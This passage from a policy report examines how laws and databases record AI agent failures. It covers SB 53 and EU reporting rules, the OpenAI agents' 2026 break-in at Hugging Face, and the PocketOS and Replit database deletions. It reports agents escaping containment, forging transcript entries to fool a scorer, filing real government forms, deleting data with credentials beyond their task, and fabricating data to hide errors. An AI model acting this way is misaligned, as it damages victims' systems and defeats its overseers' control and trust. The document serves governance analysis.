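If the first summary described three incidents, two of them from internal use, a researcher would learn that developers had acknowledged three events above a very high threshold, and could track the number from year to year. If the Office grouped the incidents by legal category, the researcher could also distinguish injuries from deception. But the summary would not include total losses or a rate per task, because developers report neither. The Office may also have to remove details that would identify a developer,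 since only a handful of companies train models this large. A summary with no incidents could mean that the models were safe, that developers failed to notice or report incidents, or that thousands of expensive failures fell below the threshold.

The Attorney General will produce a separate annual summary of reports from whistleblowers, also starting on 1 January 2027, and it too must omit names. If employees warned of many dangers in a year when developers reported no incidents, developers might be under-reporting, but employees can also report dangerous activities that have not yet led to an incident.

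Incidents can also be missing from the summary if developers follow a federal reporting standard instead. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply by following the federal standard, which need not involve sending anything to California. Such a standard may be coming. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If California accepted that process, its annual count could fall while the number of incidents rose.

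### New York and Illinois

California's law has influenced two other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to state authorities. All three laws also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage severe risks.

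New York started with a broader definition of an incident. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. New York's deadline is still much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The June 2025 bill required developers to report the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short description, which are the first three items on California's list, but not the cost.

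Illinois adds an annual independent audit. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records might find incidents the developer missed or chose not to report, which would not come to light through California's reporting form or New York's deadline. An audit of safety practices would not measure customers' losses.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that none of the three states specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53's five-year retention requirement for large developers covers only what they redact from documents they publish. A developer could file a two-sentence incident report and later delete the agent trace without breaching the act's reporting rules.

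### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and the state had found that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. The word "could" means that some near misses would count. But the definition would not cover a coding agent that deletes a database it has permission to change, because the agent does not get past any security controls.

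On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. One proposed change would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those that large developers had recently disclosed. Newsom also asked the agency about placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these ideas came from a tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

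An order was necessary because SB 53's review process does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what developers must report. Every year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the state's recommendations, published on 18 November, including expanded incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals have not changed the reporting duty. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January,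 according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A broader definition of loss of control could make the reports more relevant to ordinary costs. When an escaped agent enters a company's systems, the company must pay people to investigate and repair them, even if the agent injures nobody. Under the broader definition, California would receive reports of events with losses in the thousands or millions of dollars. But the reports would not have to mention those losses unless legislators also changed the four required items, and the victim, who knows the losses best, would still have no duty to report.

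The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published its advice on implementing SB 53 a week before the state's recommendations. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), presents the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before governments commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. The report advises that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how officials triage that information among the important early choices. Both points count against a form that requires only a short statement, since officials cannot rank incidents by severity if the reports do not describe the harm in comparable terms.

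### Should the law stay narrow?

Legislators wrote a narrow law partly to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A rule that applies to a few developers and a few extreme events costs little to follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A high threshold also suits an emergency agency, whose staff can study each of five alarming reports a year but might overlook a warning of disaster among 50,000 reports of deleted files.

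The California Legislature's stated reason for the exemption was that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Secrecy could also make the reports more candid, because competitors and journalists cannot obtain them through public records requests. But the Office can share a report with other state agencies, and SB 53 contains no safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report to punish whoever filed it. A developer's lawyers would probably still advise it to write as little as the form allows.

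Critics think the law misses too much. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, has said Newsom should have signed the original version. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that current systems do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry learns from them. It notes that the public found out about recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because California keeps its reports confidential and the public would not see them anyway. The state's decision that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify is a better reason to think the threshold is too high.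 In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) say the result is that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

The best arguments for a narrow law are about emergency warnings. They are good reasons not to send every agent failure to a disaster agency within 15 days, but they don't rule out collecting data on smaller failures. For example, deployers could report their losses once a year without distracting the Office from a catastrophe.

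### The failures that fall outside it

An agent failure can be strange and still fall well short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Hoefer describes a model in Anthropic's testing that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic voluntarily told the government about the episode. The episode does not seem to qualify under the text of the law, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer to escape monitoring.

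Failures in everyday commercial use are even further from meeting the definition. The retailer's deleted database injured nobody and caused $80,000 of damage, a tiny fraction of $1 billion. The customer-service agent's mistaken refunds and the recruitment agent's wrong salaries also injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. If one faulty model update caused such losses at thousands of companies, the total might be very large, but the developer could argue that each loss was a separate incident and far too small to report.

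Even a very large loss may not have to be reported, depending on how it happened. Suppose an agent with permission to manage a bank's records corrupts them by mistake, causing more than $1 billion in damage. The agent has not helped anyone build a weapon. It has probably not carried out a cyberattack, since the bank gave it access, and it has not evaded anyone's control if it was trying to do what its user asked. The developer could reasonably argue that this was not a critical safety incident.

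A fatal mistake could also fall outside the act. If a hospital's agent enters the wrong dose and a patient dies, the developer must report the death only if it resulted from loss of control or one of the other listed events. An agent that gets a number wrong while following its instructions and using only its intended tools is not obviously out of control.

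## Did these laws capture the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Neither law required anyone to work out what the incident cost.

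### How the incident became public

Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company didn't know which model the agent used. It had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and had informed law enforcement.

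OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after that notice. Its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using internet access they were not supposed to have, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise what this meant.

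The deadlines in California and the EU start when the developer discovers an incident, so they would probably not have led to a report about Hugging Face before 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had already told the public.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company added that the unnamed model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, which became important to the debate about EU law. It also disclosed that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services publicly but promised to notify their owners.

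Another victim was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents' base for the attack was software this customer was running, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The customer may be one of the four account holders. When reporters asked on 29 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there could be more victims.

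OpenAI treats the break-ins to the four accounts as part of the Hugging Face incident, but each account holder might reasonably consider its own a separate event.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of an investigation inside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The researchers had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

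The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the six days after 13 July when agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

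Several other subjects were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. For measuring losses, the most serious omission is the extent of the compromise, because nobody can price the damage without it.

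OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave much of the reading to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

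Despite these limits, the investigation produced far more detail than either law requires from a developer. It happened because OpenAI agreed to it. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation either.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous property damage, so only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions, which must all be met.

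This criterion requires that the model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents might have used every means available without hiding anything, and in July the public could not tell which had happened.

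The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which was the hardest condition to meet. The incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the same doubts apply to their laws.

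Evidence about the deception came out 16 days after Snow spoke. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all from small-scale trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person. A lawyer could describe that as deceiving OpenAI, which ran the test, or as cheating on an exam. Either way, it would remain doubtful whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

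This supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. Nobody can tell whether an event involved deception until someone has investigated it, yet the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure.

A mandatory report might not have told California much anyway. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public disclosures had left open, including what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI and the outside investigators voluntarily answered all three in August. OpenAI could have completed SB 53's form, which includes a date and a short description, without answering any of them. Even Arnold and Llerena's list has no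 question about what the victims lost, and the closest is how much time and effort it took to stop the harm.

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because the state would have had several ways to trigger the law. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress when he made the claim, so he had reasons to defend the earlier bill. Audits might well have caught the warning signs in May, but they would not have measured Hugging Face's losses.

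The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but the company's own models carried out this attack, and the reply gives no reason why the state should not be told about that. Newsom's spokesperson added that SB 53 was designed to be updated, although its annual review does not cover the definition of an incident.

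At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the incident.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Code of Practice gives some support to the first claim, because the attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches much better than it fits any of California's categories.

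Most of the doubts are about the status of the models, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development work on models that are not yet on the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents ended up at a real company, although OpenAI had not intended to test them on one, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

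Article 55 creates a similar problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a provider's duties begin only once it has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model ran about 95% of the agents involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, ran the rest. According to OpenAI, Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

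On a strict reading, the duty to report might depend on what that 5% did. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, an equally harmful attack might not have been reportable. This is a serious weakness because the Act could miss attacks by the most capable models. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones, often with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI's later filings followed no obvious pattern. It reported to the EU that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, even though, as The Next Web notes, they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. But when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared in September, OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

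A count of only formal reports would therefore have depended partly on how cautious OpenAI's lawyers were. It would have included the wiki, where the harm was hard to identify, and left out RubyGems.

### The Commission's questions

Despite the legal doubts, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

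In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

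Other developers have had similar incidents. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that, according to a spokesperson, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It probably would not have asked for the number of incidents if companies' reports had already given it a reliable count. The answers could provide that count and some idea of where the victims are, but the spokesperson did not list the victims' losses among the questions.

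### What the incident cost

The companies' public statements describe a good deal of repair work but put almost no figures on it.

| Who bore the cost | What is public | Figures still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Closed security flaws, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists; staff worked around the clock | Staff hours, specialists' fees, lost business |
| Hugging Face's users | Received advice to replace their access tokens and check their accounts | Number who did so, time spent |
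| Modal's customer | Agents used its software as a base | Repair costs, any computing charges |
| Holders of the four accounts | Agents used two accounts for the attack and only read data in the others | Investigation and repair costs |
| JFrog, whose software the agents exploited | Fixed a previously unknown flaw | Staff time |
| OpenAI | Spent 3 million GPU hours investigating; delayed its research | Staff time, advisers' fees, cost of the delay |

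The best dollar estimate is for OpenAI, whose agents caused the damage, and it comes from a journalist. OpenAI said in early August that it had spent 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on its investigation. For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three experts to value those hours. Their estimates ranged from $4 million to $15 million, or about $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour, depending on the type of chip. Forlini considered $7 million a safe guess.

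As Forlini notes, OpenAI may have diverted chips from its research instead of spending that money on top of its normal budget. In that case, the real loss is the research it did not do. The estimate also leaves out staff and outside advisers, and it stops in early August, while the investigation was still going on. OpenAI wrote that its security work and the pause in training came "at significant cost" but gave no sum.

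Even a stated sum can be ambiguous. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a 70% margin on computing. If that margin applied to these credits, providing them cost OpenAI about $120,000. Anyone recording losses would have to state which figure they used.

The largest figure connected with the incident, $100 million, is a request for computing power rather than a measure of loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit that amount and to release the agents' traces. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains that the computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. Someone compiling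 a database from headlines could easily record the $100 million as damage.

The harm to Hugging Face's users is also unknown. If 100,000 of them had each spent ten minutes replacing access tokens and checking their accounts, as the company advised, they would have lost almost 17,000 hours of work in total, but none would have had any reason to report it.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, which gives a rough measure of exposure, and that about 700 joined the attack. But the agents were running with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The share of agents that attacked Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to how often the agents companies use at work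 will do the same.

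## What do company postmortems and public databases record?

Software companies were publishing postmortems long before they had AI agents, mostly after outages. A postmortem is a company's own account of what failed and why, and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in is a recent example. Customers who have lost work want to know what went wrong and whether it will happen again, and engineers at other companies can use postmortems to check their own systems for the same weakness.

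A typical postmortem covers the timeline, which services failed and for whom, the technical cause, and the changes meant to prevent a repeat. Many companies try to keep it "blameless", which means the writer explains what made a mistake possible without singling out the employee who made it. Postmortems don't usually include a loss figure.

When an agent fails, the customer often describes the failure on social media before the vendor responds, as happened with Replit in 2025 and Railway in 2026.

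### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, the agent ignored his instructions not to change the code, deleted a live database and fabricated data that hid the error. Lemkin described the incident on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) cite it in *Scheming in the wild* as an example of a failure that surfaced there first, and write that the attention forced Replit to update its agent.

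Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and said Replit would start automatically separating test databases from live ones. A refund is a poor measure of the loss because it depends on what Lemkin had paid Replit rather than on the work he lost.

The accounts differ on whether the data survived. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and reported that it worked. The OECD's entry describes the harm as "permanent data loss".

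### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's database, which Railway hosted. Cursor supplied the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X a little over a day after the incident. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. To do that it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to Railway, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains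 and did not realise that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

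Railway responded on its blog, where Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Railway's system had accepted the command because it came with a valid token. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice dated 1 May. Neither ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* nor PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a response from Cursor or Anthropic.

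### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane claimed that every Railway token gave its holder full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. A narrower token could have kept the agent away from the live database, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that allows changes to domains and forbids deletions. He admits that Railway did not make it obvious which type to choose. Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway's explanation of the missing delay "appears to admit some culpability".

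They also disagree about the backups. Crane cited a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Yet in its notice of 1 May, Railway said the old type of deletion had "no recovery path". Most likely, Railway's staff could recover the data but customers could not. Crane had no way to know this, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told him whether recovery was possible.

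Railway may not have recovered everything. Abdelwahab wrote that it did, but PC Gamer reports that Railway found "a more recent backup", which might lack the last few hours of bookings.

The length of the outage is a bigger problem for anyone estimating the cost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives it as 30 hours, but Crane's "30+ hours" was the time between the deletion and his post. His customers were already working again from the old backup by then, so the software was down for less time than the OECD's entry implies. Their recent bookings were missing for longer than 30 hours. PC Gamer describes several days of panic, and Crane said he was up for two days straight.

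The accounts also disagree on who was at fault. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, although he later conceded that PocketOS should not have kept a production key on its computer. The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes, thought PocketOS was foolish to let the agent work without strict supervision. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be unreliable.

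Crane did not put a figure on his loss. The only loss in his post with a dollar value is $57,000, from an earlier deletion unrelated to PocketOS. He describes several measurable losses: two days of his own time, his customers' emergency work, weeks of sorting out Stripe accounts, and a lawyer's time. The data Railway later recovered probably included some of the bookings that the rental firms had already spent hours rebuilding.

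### Other accounts from 2026

Failures at small firms may leave only a short public record. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by johanstivenrengifo on Railway's support forum, describes what happened after the customer asked an AI agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted the database, set up a new one, and replaced a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups with an empty disk. The customer marked the thread as solved, but nobody replied, and readers cannot tell whether the data was recovered.

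| Account | Duration | Who was affected | Cause | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane on PocketOS | Hours since the deletion, not length of outage | Car rental firms; no number | Agent's decision, broad token, no confirmation step | No sum |
| Abdelwahab on PocketOS | None | One unnamed customer | Agent's decision, broad token, no delay on deletion | No sum |
| johanstivenrengifo | None | The customer | Agent's response to a connection error | No sum |
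| OpenAI on Hugging Face | Dated timeline | Hugging Face and four unnamed account holders | Detailed | Computing hours, no dollar sum |

All four accounts explain the cause to some extent, but none gives a total cost in money. The fullest is from OpenAI, which had far more staff to investigate and was under much more pressure from governments.

A failure at a large company may also stay internal. ITPro mentions a breach at Meta in which an engineer followed an AI agent's advice. According to the AI Incident Database's title for the case, this exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. If a mistake like that has no outside victim, the public will hear of it only if the company, an employee or a journalist discloses it.

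### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public website where anyone can submit reports of harm involving AI. Many of the reports are news articles. Editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number, so ten articles about it should count as one incident.

The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS case as *Incident 1469* and groups three reports under that number. The entry describes the deletion, the broad token, the disruption to car rental firms and Railway's help in recovering the data. Its short description does not include how long the outage lasted or what it cost.

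The number of entries is a poor guide to how often agents fail. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. Eleven are in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, but some of these are crimes that people committed with AI's help, such as a phishing operation and an extortion attempt. Atherton warns against using the size of a group to measure how often such incidents happen. The batch contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo, for example, because he noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Editors may also add an incident years after it happened, as they did with an earthquake warning system that failed in February 2023.

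Sums of money appear mostly in the fraud cases. Titles in Atherton's list describe a British father who lost £140,000 to a fake investment promotion and a Canadian pensioner who lost nearly $1 million. In one of the agent cases, somebody used a Morse code message to trick a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in tokens. Losses from fraud are easier to record because the thief takes a definite amount, whereas somebody has to work out what a deleted database was worth.

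Researchers have tried to add information about harm to the AI Incident Database. An early classification scheme had a field for total financial cost, but the database shows only 12 incidents with the scheme's financial harm label. CSET later developed a more detailed scheme and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between 2022 and 2024, then discontinued the work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes CSET's scheme as an example of what such labelling could achieve.

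MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's scheme by grading cases from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on ten kinds of harm, including financial loss and property damage. The grades help researchers find the worst cases, but they can't be added up, because two incidents at grade 3 may not do as much harm as one at grade 4.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD runs a much larger, mostly automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its cases come from reputable international news outlets, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AI then writes a summary of the event and a reason for calling it an incident or a hazard. The OECD listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026, while the AI Incident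 Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

Automation makes this scale possible, but the PocketOS entry has several flaws that an editor might have caught. It gives the misleading figure of 30 hours and does not mention that Railway recovered the data. It also lists "real estate" as an industry involved, perhaps because the summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform". An insurer searching for losses among car rental firms could miss the entry, and one searching among property companies would find it by mistake.

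The monitor labels the harm to PocketOS as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", but doesn't record an amount. The OECD also applies the "Economic/Property" label to Barclays, where more use of AI led the bank to cut its workforce by 5%. Job losses are a real economic harm to workers, but they have little in common with the cost of an agent's mistake, and the label alone doesn't distinguish the two.

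The OECD's common reporting framework, which is separate from the monitor, would do little to fill the gap. Its criterion for economic losses is optional, and even if it were mandatory, software that reads news articles could not report losses that the victim never disclosed to journalists.

One entry in the monitor can also cover hundreds of events. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* treats a study of nearly 700 separate cases as a single incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) does the same with more than 300 cases from July. Both sets of cases came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that looks for agent failures on social media.

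### Counting failures from posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the centre think news-based databases are biased towards stories that are new, emotional or deadly. A coding agent that gets around a restriction and deletes some files is unlikely to make the news, but its user may well post a screenshot. The team therefore searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

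This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these on a scale up to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the user or developer does not share. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5. After removing duplicates and experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

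In a test of the scoring on 52 posts, two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a statistical scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude agreed with the experts' combined view at 0.77. This is fairly good evidence that Claude applied the rules as a person would, although 52 posts is a small sample. It is also a slight concern that Claude is made by Anthropic, since the incidents it judged often involved Anthropic's own products.

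A correct score doesn't prove that a post is true, because users can fake a screenshot or leave out an instruction that explains the agent's behaviour. The researchers told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and doubtful stories, but they accept that some false reports probably remain. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Regulators can learn from the pattern of those reports even though not every report is reliable.

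The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not easily explain the increase. The researchers acknowledge that much wider use of agents might explain it, and that users may have become better at posting good evidence. Without a measure of how much agents were used, nobody can tell whether the risk per task rose.

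The main limitation for measuring costs is what the researchers chose to count. They instructed the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which score below 5 and are excluded. An agent that destroys a company's records because it honestly mistakes a live database for a test copy could therefore be left out, yet the count includes an agent that pretended to be a different model for seven hours. The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that offered some code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it. The incident's score of 8 reflects the agent's persistence and manipulation, not how much the volunteer lost. The model scored harm separately, and the researchers intended that score as a guide to which cases deserved more investigation.

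Removing duplicates can also introduce errors. The researchers merged groups of posts about the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they appeared within 60 days of each other and used similar enough language. This stops one viral story from being counted many times, but it could also combine two companies' separate losses into one incident. The researchers say their total may be slightly too high or too low.

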